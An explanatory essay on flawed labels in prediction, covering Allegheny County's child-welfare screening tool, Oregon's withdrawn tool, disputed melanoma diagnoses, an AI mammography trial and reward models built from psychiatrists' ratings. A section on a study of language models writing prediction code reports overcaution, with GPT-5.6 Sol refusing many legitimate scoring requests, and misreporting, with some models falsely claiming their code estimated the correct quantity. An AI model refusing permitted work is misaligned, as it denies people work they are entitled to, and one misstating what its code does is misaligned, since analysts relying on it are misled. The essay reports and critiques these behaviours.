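American child-welfare agencies run hotlines for reports of suspected abuse or neglect. A call screener gathers the facts and, with a supervisor, decides whether to send an investigator or close the report. A child can die if they close the wrong report, and an unnecessary investigation can lead to a family's separation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff must investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). They decide whether to investigate reports that allege only a risk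 of harm, which made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017.

Since August 2016, the county's screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that scores each report from 1 to 20. It draws on records of earlier child-welfare cases, jail stays and juvenile probation. It was the first tool of its kind in child welfare.

### What the scores predict

No agency has a record of which children suffer maltreatment, so the builders of Allegheny County's risk score had to choose proxies. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes two used in the first version. One model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate.

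In late 2018, the county dropped the second prediction. It had found that scores for repeat reports were less closely related to serious abuse and neglect, and that Black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage. Screeners also found the high-scoring calls less convincing.

Critics say that the tool merely predicts the child-welfare system's own decisions. The county replies that foster placement is "reasonably independent" of its agency, because a judge orders each placement and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. The judge does make the final decision, but only about families that the agency brings to court. A placement shows that a court thought removal was necessary, but it does not measure maltreatment.

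### How help makes a family look safe

Suppose an agency has files on two kinds of families, 100 of each, and the label is whether a family is reported to the hotline again within six months. Screeners thought families of the first kind were in danger and investigated 90 of them. The investigations led to counseling and home visits, which worked well. Screeners investigated only 10 families of the second kind.

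| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| New report if investigated | 20% | 20% |
| New report if not investigated | 60% | 30% |
| New report in the files | 24% | 29% |

A model trained on all 200 families learns the rates in the bottom row, so it ranks the second kind of family as higher risk. But without an investigation, the first kind is twice as likely as the second to have a new report. Screeners who followed the model would close reports on the families that investigations had helped most.

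*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses real Allegheny data, in which screeners investigated about half of the reports. It estimates that 30% of children would have a new report without an investigation and 20% with one. The recorded rate was 25%, five percentage points below the estimated rate without an investigation. This average error is modest, but it will be larger for the kinds of family that screeners investigate most often and help most.

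Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, call this a self-defeating prophecy and use the pneumonia patients with asthma as their example. They consider self-fulfilling prophecies more insidious, because the predictions keep coming true and nobody notices the mistake. A foster-care label carries some of that risk, because if a high score leads to an investigation, and investigations are the usual route to foster care, the score helps produce the outcome it predicted. Allegheny County limits this by hiding the score from investigators, but it can't remove the effect of the investigation itself.

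### Recovering the risk without an investigation

Let X stand for the facts known about a family when the call comes in. T is the past decision, 1 for an investigation and 0 for none, and Y is the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome that the family would have had without an investigation. The agency wants to know E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for families with those facts. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever past screeners decided. If screeners' choices among similar families had nothing to do with the families' prospects, then

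E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | X] = share investigated × reduction in risk from investigating.

The difference is 36 percentage points (0.9 × 40) for the first kind of family and one point (0.1 × 10) for the second.

Zhang and Coston give two formulas that recover the wanted quantity from the recorded one. The first uses only untreated cases, which here means families that nobody investigated:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

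In the example, 6 of the 10 uninvestigated families of the first kind had a new report, as did 27 of the 90 uninvestigated families of the second kind. A model trained on these 100 families learns the correct rates, 60% for the first kind and 30% for the second.

The second formula uses weights:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY | X], where w = 1/p₀(X) if T = 0, and w = 0 if T = 1.

Here p₀(X) is the share of families with facts X that screeners did not investigate. It is 10% for the first kind, so each uninvestigated family of that kind counts ten times, and the six new reports become 60 per 100 families. The weights restore the original mix of families. This helps when one simple model has to fit all of them, because without the weights the first kind would make up a tenth of the training data instead of half.

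Both formulas depend on four assumptions, and a child-welfare agency could violate any of them.

- **Conditional ignorability.** Among families with the same recorded facts, the decision to investigate must be unrelated to what would happen without an investigation. If screeners closed ten reports because the callers sounded unreliable, and no database field records that, the 60% rate is probably too low for the other ninety families.
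- **Overlap.** Screeners must have left some families of every kind uninvestigated. Pennsylvania's rule on physical and sexual abuse reports leaves none, so neither formula can estimate the risk for those children.
- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome of an uninvestigated family must be its outcome without intervention. But Allegheny screeners can also offer services without opening an investigation, and those services may help.
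- **No interference.** Investigating one child must not change another child's outcome, which is doubtful for siblings or cousins who appear in separate reports.

Even if all four hold, the estimate can be imprecise. With only ten uninvestigated families of the first kind, chance would typically shift the 60% by about 15 percentage points.

Allegheny's supervisors have unintentionally preserved the overlap in risk scores between children who were investigated and children who were not. The first version of the tool marked the highest-scoring reports for "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors could override this, and staff investigated only 61% of those reports. Outcomes in the other 39% show what happens to high-scoring children without an investigation. In 2019 the county was considering stronger measures to make decisions follow the score, which would have left fewer such cases for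 training the next model.

### Why the proxy remains

The formulas work for any outcome the agency puts in place of Y, including a bad one. A model trained only on uninvestigated families predicts whether somebody will call the hotline again. If neighbors and teachers report some families more readily than others for the same conduct, the corrected model will still rate those families as more dangerous. Zhang and Coston therefore treat decision dependency as the easier flaw. An analyst can restrict or reweight the data because past decisions are in the files, but the files don't show which unreported children were harmed.

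The county can partly check the scores against hospital records. Under the first version, 0.65% of children with the highest foster-care score had hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. For the second version, the county found that scores also rose with injuries from abuse. These checks show that the score is related to real harm, but not that Black and White children with the same score are in equal danger. They also miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit.

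The 2018 revision therefore involved a trade-off. The repeat-report score was a poor measure of maltreatment, but it estimated what would happen if the county closed the report. Foster placement is more closely tied to serious harm, but if an investigation leads to services that keep a child safely at home, the child's placement label is zero. A screener deciding which children need an investigation could mistake such a child for one who was never in danger.

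### Language models asked to build the score

Analysts increasingly ask AI systems to write their prediction code, so Zhang and Coston tested whether large language models deal with decision dependency. They cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favor. If analysts defer this much, they may use a model's choice of target without checking it.

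The researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a dataset and ten sample rows, and asked for Python code. In the child-welfare setting, the models had to predict new hotline reports from synthetic records. In the other two settings, they had to predict health-care costs for patients who might join a care-management program, and earnings for people who might join job training. The request had seven versions, ranging from no guidance to full instructions. Each model answered each version 30 times per dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the code without running it. It agreed with a human author in 104 of 105 checks of whether newer models' code estimated the right quantity.

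The table gives the share of child-welfare responses whose code estimated the risk without an investigation.

| Added to the request | Six initial models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 23% |
| How staff will use the score and how investigations may affect outcomes | 51% | 100% |
| The same, with a brief statement of the target | 56% | 99% |
| The same, with the target defined in full | 68% | 100% |
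| The target in formal notation, with the ignorability assumption | 93% | 100% |
| An instruction to train only on uninvestigated cases | 99% | 100% |
| Notation, assumption and instruction together | 99% | 100% |

With full instructions, the models produced the right procedure in 99–100% of responses in all three settings. Without guidance, the newer models succeeded in 78% of employment responses but only 2% of health-care ones. The researchers suspect the models had seen the employment data during training, since it is well known in research on causal methods. In the health-care data, only 0.9% of patients had joined the program, so ignoring its effect would usually do less damage than in child welfare.

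Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses (86 of 150) described the flaw but left it in the code. GPT-6 Astra explained the problem in 28 of its 30 responses and fixed it in none, while Claude Opus 5.5 fixed it in 24. In 63 of the 86 cases, the response warned that its predictions did not estimate the risk a child would face without intervention. The request asked for a model of new reports to "inform future screening decisions", so these responses did part of what the user wanted and were honest about the rest. An analyst who copied the code without reading the explanation would still get the wrong ranking.

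Some of the initial models made misleading claims, nearly always that the code estimated the right quantity when it did not. Across the three settings, 8.1% of their responses made such claims when the request explained how staff would use the score, compared with 3.8% when it gave no guidance. The rate for newer models was close to zero.

Models that were told which procedure to use usually did not explain when it is valid. Among responses that correctly followed the instruction to train only on untreated cases, just 2.4% of those from the initial models and 21% of those from the newer ones named any of the necessary assumptions. In the health-care setting, even perfect code would have predicted cost, which is a flawed measure of illness.

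### Assistants that declined

Forty-four child-welfare responses, 43 from GPT-5.6 Sol and one from GPT-5, declined to build a model that scored individual children. They objected to ranking or prioritizing individual children and families. GPT-5.6 Sol instead wrote code for aggregate analyses, such as the rate of new reports after each screening decision. GPT-5 offered a written outline without code.

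These responses have some merit, because a user who asks for a score for children without saying who will use it, or how, gives good reason for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol also built 39 child-welfare models without guidance, and none estimated the right quantity, so declining at least spared the user a faulty model.

But the refusals don't look like considered judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 21 of 60 requests without guidance and only 2 of 180 that described in plain language how the agency would use the score. According to those descriptions, which the model could not check, the score would help decide whom to investigate, and that is the use that calls for caution. The model also declined 10 of 60 requests that told it to train on uninvestigated cases, though whenever it wrote code for these requests, the code was correct. It objected to scoring children at all, so fixing the training data did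 not resolve the objection.

The aggregate analysis has the same flaw as the model it replaced. In the example of 200 families, 20% of investigated families and 33% of the others had a new report, so investigations appear to reduce the risk by 13 percentage points. The true average reduction is 25 points. The comparison understates it because screeners mostly investigated the families at higher risk.

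On balance, these responses were more of an obstacle than a safeguard. They would have stopped a researcher auditing an existing tool as readily as an agency building one, and either could have asked again. A more useful assistant would have asked what decision the score was for, explained the problem with the labels, and stated what the corrected code assumes. None of the newer models declined. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to take such objections seriously but not to rely on a language model to raise them. They also stress that a valid procedure doesn't settle whether an agency should use the result.

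### Oregon's withdrawal

Oregon began using its own Safety at Screening Tool, modeled on Allegheny's, in 2018. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, explained in 2019 that the tool's builders had trained two models to account for the effect of past screening decisions on outcomes. One was trained on investigated reports to predict removal from home, and the other on uninvestigated reports to predict a later investigation. Among children with the highest score for a later investigation, 75% of those not initially investigated had a later investigation within two years, compared with 62% of those initially investigated. The initial investigations may have helped prevent later ones, although the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

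The labels were still weak because a later investigation happens only if someone calls and a screener acts on the call, so the tool learned from the same kind of decision it was meant to improve. Oregon also set different cutoffs for different racial groups to balance their error rates. One group's false positive rate fell from 34% to 27%, while the others ended at 20% or 21%. But like any fairness constraint based on recorded outcomes, this correction could not remove bias in the records.

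In May 2022, the department told its staff they would stop using the tool at the end of June. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the stated aim was to reduce disparities in who gets investigated. Weeks earlier, the Associated Press had reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's tool. US Senator Ron Wyden had also asked the department about bias. A spokesman declined to say which disparities had influenced the decision, and said the state had long been considering a change.

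Without those details, the Oregon case is weak evidence that bad labels justify giving up prediction. The state also kept assessing risk, switching to Structured Decision Making, a system of manual assessments that many other agencies use.

### The defense of the Allegheny tool

In a review of the research on its tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) argues that manual assessments are worse because staff have to fill them in, often with subjective answers, and few agencies have tested them locally. In a California comparison, 75% of the children a predictive model rated very high risk entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group picked by Structured Decision Making. However, this test favors the model for the same reason that counting arrests favors risk scores over judges.

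The county also compares the tool with its own earlier practice. Before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Among those highest-risk children, nine in ten were reported again if the county closed the first report, and half entered foster care if it investigated. These large differences suggest that screeners were missing useful information in the files.

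The county cites a study in which the gap between Black and White children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk reports. Two of the study's three authors had helped build the tool, but an outside team from Stanford also found that the overall gap had narrowed, by 32%. Neither result shows that the score measures danger equally well for Black and White children.

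A randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, provides better evidence because it measured hospital visits for injuries, which don't depend on a screener's or judge's decision. The gap between Black and White children in those visits fell by 56%. A score trained on a doubtful label may still improve decisions, although a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that children were safer overall.

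Carnegie Mellon researchers found that the tool at first flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation. County officials called the research "hypothetical" and pointed out that staff can override the score. HRDAG (2023), a group that analyzes data on human rights, and the American Civil Liberties Union investigated whether the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. In discussion groups, parents, lawyers and social workers said that the money would do more good if it went to families. The county replied that many of the participants' concerns did not appear justified.

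Staff use their discretion. When a fault in the tool's first year caused it to display wrong scores, Allegheny screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. This limits how much harm or good the scores can do.

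Allegheny County was still using the tool in late October 2026, and had expanded the use of low scores to close reports. In 2019 the software recommended closing a report by default if the score was 10 or lower and every child was at least 12. By April 2024 the limits were a score of 12 and an age of 7. Supervisors can override this default too, but if a family looks safe only because past investigations helped similar families, this is where it would most likely go without an investigation.

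The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has also changed how it describes the score. An older version of its web page said that the score predicts "future involvement in child welfare". The current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The county's 2024 review describes the target as a judge's order to remove the child, so the current page gives the construct rather than the target.

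## Early melanoma: a diagnosis on which pathologists disagree

Doctors who suspect melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill, cut the mole out, so they never learn what it would have done if left alone. A child-welfare agency, by contrast, has records of families it chose not to investigate. A pathologist then looks at a thin slice of the mole under a microscope and decides whether it was cancer. Builders of skin-cancer classifiers use that decision as the label.

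### What a biopsy label records

Some builders have used a cheaper label, the opinion of dermatologists looking at a photograph. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) compared this label with biopsy results for 804 photographs of moles and melanomas, each judged by about 21 dermatologists. The majority opinion matched the biopsy for 527 photographs. A neural network trained and tested on the dermatologists' labels was right 75% of the time, and one trained and tested on biopsy labels was right 74% of the time. When the training labels came from one source and the test labels from the other, accuracy fell to 64%. Testing against biopsies revealed that the network trained on the dermatologists' labels had also learned their mistakes.

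Hekler and colleagues recommend training on biopsy results. But a network trained on biopsies can learn pathologists' habits in the same way, and nobody has better labels that would expose them. When a hospital used spending as a measure of illness, blood tests in its own files showed the error, but no test in a patient's file shows how a mole would have developed if it had not been removed.

In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019), the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the physician H. Gilbert Welch argue that doctors and patients want to know whether a tumor will cause symptoms or death if left untreated. Healthcare IT News quotes them calling cancer in this sense a "dynamic process" and the pathologist's reading a "static observation". The label records how the tumor looked on one day, but the construct of interest is how it will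 develop.

The gap between the two leads to overdiagnosis. Elder (2024), in *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, defines this as a diagnosis of melanoma in a growth that could not have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. Overdiagnosis differs from an ordinary mistake because the pathologist may have applied the current criteria correctly. It can happen when screening finds more harmless growths or when pathologists widen the definition of the disease.

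### How far pathologists agree

Two pathologists who each call 10% of lesions melanoma will agree on 82% of lesions by chance alone, so a high rate of agreement can mean little. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agree on 91% of lesions, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

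In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues had eight pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, read slides of 792 suspicious lesions removed at eight German university hospitals. The pathologists sorted the lesions into invasive melanoma, in situ melanoma (in which the abnormal cells have not grown below the outer layer of the skin), moles, and everything else. All eight agreed on 424 lesions, or 54%.

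| Final label | Lesions | All eight agreed | No majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | 199 | 97 | 37 | 0.725 |
| In situ melanoma | 73 | 10 | 6 | 0.428 |
| Mole | 373 | 238 | 18 | 0.742 |
| Other | 147 | 79 | 11 | 0.807 |

Agreement was lowest on early melanoma. Among invasive melanomas thicker than 1 mm, the readers were unanimous on 74 of 96. Among those up to 1 mm thick, they were unanimous on 23 of 103, and on 34 no diagnosis had a majority of five. Some of these disputes may have been about whether a melanoma had become invasive, which wouldn't affect the labels for a classifier that predicts only "cancer" or "not cancer".

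The most experienced reader decided the diagnosis in all 72 cases where the panel had no majority. That reader also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, which probably helps explain why 37 of the 72 received that label. The researchers offer the dataset to other scientists as a more reliable basis for training AI. It probably is for most lesions, but a third of its labels for thin invasive melanoma depend on that one reader's opinion.

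Pathologists also disagree with themselves. The medical news site the limbic describes a large study that grouped severely abnormal moles and in situ melanomas into one class of borderline lesions. Pathologists disagreed with one another on 55% of readings in this class, and with their own earlier reading on 40%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from uncertainty about hard cases, which more readings would partly average out. The rest may be settled differences of opinion, like those Chew and colleagues found among people labeling sentences. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) reports that pathologists in the same study matched the reference diagnosis for 92% of benign moles, but for only 40% of these borderline lesions and 43% of the thinnest invasive melanomas.

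More readings cannot correct for a change in the whole profession's threshold for diagnosing melanoma. *Increased diagnosis of thin superficial spreading melanomas* (Frangos, Duncan and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of 40 slides that pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital had read between 1988 and 1990. They had diagnosed 11 as melanoma and 29 as severely abnormal but benign moles. Nine pathologists read the slides again about 20 years later and diagnosed an average of 18 as melanoma.

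Elder says that about a third of the lesions originally diagnosed as moles were rediagnosed as melanomas in this study. The averages suggest about seven of the 29, or a quarter, and only four were called melanoma by a majority of the readers. The readers also had to choose between two diagnoses from a single slide, with no information about the patient. Still, the majority diagnosis changed only from mole to melanoma, since most readers confirmed each of the 11 original melanomas. Kittler (2021), in *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, also writes that pathologists began to lower their threshold for diagnosing in situ melanoma around the mid-1990s.

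The diagnostic threshold also depends on a pathologist's training. Greco and colleagues cite research in which specialists in skin pathology gave the same lesions more severe diagnoses than general pathologists. A classifier will reproduce the threshold that the pathologists who labeled its training slides used at the time.

### Estimates of overdiagnosis

Most evidence of overdiagnosis comes from comparing diagnoses with deaths. Greco and colleagues report that the rate of in situ melanoma in Denmark rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019. Biopsies increased too, while the death rate from melanoma hardly changed.

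Dangerous melanomas may have become more common, with doctors removing the additional ones in time. Elder considers this implausible as the main explanation, because screening would have had to catch nearly all of them to keep deaths from rising. This is a good argument that overdiagnosis is common, but it doesn't establish how common.

Estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely. Greco and colleagues cite reviews that put it at roughly 29% to 60% of all melanomas, and an Australian study that put it at two thirds to three quarters of in situ melanomas. *Melan-Dx* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an American study which estimated that 50% of melanomas diagnosed in white men in 2018, and 65% of those in white women, were overdiagnosed.

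Such figures depend on a guess about how many melanomas doctors would have found without the additional testing. Suppose a region used to record 25 melanomas a year and now records 100. If the true risk has stayed the same, 75 of the 100 are overdiagnosed, but if it has doubled, only 50 are. The radiologist Daniel Kopans has attacked Welch's estimates for breast cancer on these grounds. In *New NEJM paper offers rehash on "overdiagnosis"*, he argues that with the correct underlying rate, the number of invasive breast cancers in 2008 was lower than expected, not higher.

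Even a precise estimate of the overdiagnosis rate would not identify the overdiagnosed patients. If half of all melanomas were harmless, someone building a model still wouldn't know which labels to change.

### No gold standard, and a third category

Adamson and Welch conclude that machine learning cannot supply the missing standard, because a classifier trained on pathologists' answers can at best reproduce them. They expect it to be more consistent, which is an advantage when pathologists reverse themselves on 40% of borderline cases, but it could still be consistently wrong about which tumors are dangerous. They also worry that faster and cheaper readings will encourage doctors to take more biopsies, which would increase overdiagnosis even if the classifier were as good as a pathologist.

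Adamson and Welch propose that a diverse panel of pathologists read every training slide and sort the slides into three categories: unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, and disputed. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, reports that disputed lesions would get further attention from a pathologist and possibly more conservative treatment. In their Miami Herald opinion piece, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch add that patients should be more optimistic about an early cancer if pathologists disagreed about it.

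This is a partial refusal because the model still classifies the clear cases. Where experts split, it predicts the split instead of "cancer" or "not cancer". Panel votes measure disagreement directly, so the label for these lesions is the same as what it stands for. Merely abstaining on uncertain scores would not capture this disagreement, because a model trained on one pathologist's verdicts could give a confident score to a lesion that divides a panel.

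The size of the third category depends on how many pathologists are on the panel and how many of them must agree. Suppose each pathologist independently has a 90% chance of calling a certain lesion cancer. A panel of three will be unanimous 73% of the time, and a panel of eight only 43%. In the German study, 46% of lesions would be disputed if all eight readers had to agree on one of the four diagnoses, too many for the category to be much help to a busy clinic. If five were enough, only 9% would be disputed.

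Unanimous labels can also be wrong. Eight pathologists who learned the same criteria may all call a harmless growth melanoma, and it would not be placed in the third category. The proposal is therefore better at preventing false certainty than overdiagnosis. Doctors must also still decide, after the mole is removed, whether to cut out more of the surrounding skin, how often to examine the patient, and whether to tell the patient that it was cancer.

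Two recent projects could have used a disputed category but did not. Haggenmüller and colleagues had eight votes on every lesion but gave each lesion a single final label. Melan-Dx, which Yao and colleagues published in January 2026, sorts images of skin tissue into 40 diagnoses, or into melanoma and non-melanoma. Two pathologists, one of them Elder, matched the images to the diagnoses. Some of the 40 are intermediate diagnoses, such as "atypical Spitz tumor", but they don't record whether pathologists agree. The best version was right about melanoma 87% of the time, judged by those labels.

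### Panels, molecular tests and survival

Haggenmüller and colleagues would rather improve the labels. They recommend that at least two pathologists read each case, or that hospitals use online panels for ambiguous ones. The need is clear in 11 cases, where all eight experts agreed on a diagnosis that differed from the hospital's. One hospital already required two pathologists to confirm every melanoma and routinely used special stains. Its diagnoses differed from the panel's in 6% of cases, compared with 17% to 20% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. Differences in its patients or its use of preoperative imaging may explain some of that gap. A second reader can catch mistakes, but a majority vote on a borderline lesion only shows which opinion is more common.

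Molecular tests detect genetic changes or proteins that are typical of melanoma, so they don't depend on how the cells look. Elder points out that researchers have mostly checked these tests against expert diagnosis instead of deaths. This limits their value as a second source of truth, because a test tuned to agree with pathologists can't show that the pathologists are wrong. Elder notes some exceptions, including a study that linked certain genetic changes to how patients fared. Tests linked to patient outcomes in this way would be more useful as labels.

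Long-term outcomes are closer to what patients care about. Elder cites a group of almost 1,000 patients under 44 with thin melanomas, none of whom died of the disease within seven years, and calls this direct evidence of overdiagnosis. That overstates the evidence, because doctors treat melanomas by removing them. The patients may have survived because the growths were harmless or because surgery cured them. The survival of the pneumonia patients with asthma was similarly ambiguous. The correction that Zhang and Coston describe for child welfare would need similar patients whose melanomas doctors had left in place, and there are hardly any. Greco and colleagues note that American guidelines now allow doctors to watch some in situ melanomas instead of operating, particularly in patients who are frail or near the end of life. Those patients are too unusual, and often won't live long enough,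 to show what the same growths would do in a healthy person of 40.

Survival data can still support a more limited change. Elder proposes calling melanomas growths "of low malignant potential" if they meet strict criteria, such as being at most 0.8 mm thick with no dividing cells. To justify the new name, researchers need to show only that patients do well after removal. A classifier could learn to predict that outcome, but a doctor could not use it to determine whether the removal was necessary.

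### Judging a tool by what happens to patients

A randomized trial can test a tool without a trustworthy label for each patient, as the Utah trial of pretrial scores did. The best example in cancer screening is a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, with 105,934 women. In one group, software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

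Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. This number is a better test of a tool than the number of cancers found at screening, because flagging harmless growths does not improve it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

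| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. The AI-supported screening also required 44% fewer readings, with about the same rate of false alarms. These results are a strong case for using the software to save radiologists' time.

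The trial leaves the question of overdiagnosis open. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of dangerous cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Doctors would have found some of the additional cancers later anyway, and finding them early may have helped, but others may never have caused harm.

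Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that of the 76 additional cancers found in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. There was no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth in the milk ducts that doctors often suspect is harmless. The researchers concede that nine additional growths of intermediate grade could add to overdiagnosis. Less reassuringly, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the lowest grade.

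The trial still relied partly on pathologists' labels. Hernström and colleagues used pathology reports to decide which women had cancer, so an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success for screening. Gommers and colleagues report that screening caught 81% of cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other group. In the extreme case that all 65 additional cancers were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's figure to 77%. This problem affects interval cancers less because most of them were invasive. In an American study described in The Pathologist, pathologists matched the reference diagnosis for 96% of invasive breast cancers but only 48% of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer.

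Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If the software only found cancers sooner, the AI group should have fewer in the following years, and the totals should converge. If the gap persists while both groups get the same screening, overdiagnosis is the likely reason. The lead researcher, Kristina Lång, says further studies will follow these women through future rounds.

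For melanoma, the outcomes to compare would be thick tumors and deaths. Greco and colleagues describe a large American skin-screening program that found more thin melanomas but did not reduce the number of thicker ones. An AI tool that was better than dermatologists at finding thin melanomas could have the same result, and measuring its accuracy against biopsy labels would not show this.

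## Psychiatrists rating chatbot replies: reward models and contested judgments

When psychiatrists disagree about how a chatbot should answer a suicidal person, they may disagree about what a good answer is, and then no better test could settle the matter. Whether a mole would have spread if a surgeon hadn't removed it, by contrast, has a true answer even if nobody can find it out. AI companies still have to turn the psychiatrists' judgments into scores, because standard chatbot training requires one for every reply.

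### From comparisons to a score

People find it hard to define a good reply but fairly easy to choose the better of two. Companies therefore show raters a prompt with two replies and record which one each rater prefers. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe the usual next step. A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers the first reply:

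P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing.

For each choice a rater made, the training program calculates a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reply the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73%, and 1.31 if it was 27%. The program adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible.

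The company then uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot produces several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a second program adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Raters don't have to see these replies. If the reward model has learned that raters tend to choose long or polite replies, the chatbot will learn to write them.

Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models as reward models on a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and all had an AUC below 0.74. Adding explicit measures, such as a reply's length and whether it refused the request, raised the best AUC to 0.84. The labels are part of the difficulty. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts agreement between annotators on Anthropic's data at only about 63%.

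### How one score hides two camps

Suppose a user hints at suicidal thoughts. Reply A gives the number of a crisis line and urges the user to call now. Reply B asks what has been happening and keeps the conversation going. Of 100 clinicians, 60 always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. The best-fitting gap makes the formula equal 60%:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

Suppose instead that all 100 clinicians find the replies nearly equal, and each would pick A six times out of ten. The best-fitting gap is again 0.41. The scores are the same whether everyone mildly prefers A or two camps firmly disagree.

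Training can then make the chatbot almost always give the reply that only a modest majority prefers. Companies usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. With a common form of this penalty at strength β, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot then gives reply A 98% of the time, although 40% of the clinicians think it is the wrong one.

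A choice between two replies also doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one. If the 60 clinicians think A is slightly better and the 40 think it is dangerous, A still gets the higher score. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, this training amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. The top-ranked option may not have the highest average benefit.

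### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree well enough to supply such labels. The researchers wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and varied how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. They collected 360 replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practiced together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, then each scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it.

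The researchers mainly measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. Under the guideline they used, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, where 0 means chance agreement.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
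|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

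Agreement was poor on every factor. Four of the alphas were negative, but only the one for boundaries was clearly below zero. The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and when to see a professional.

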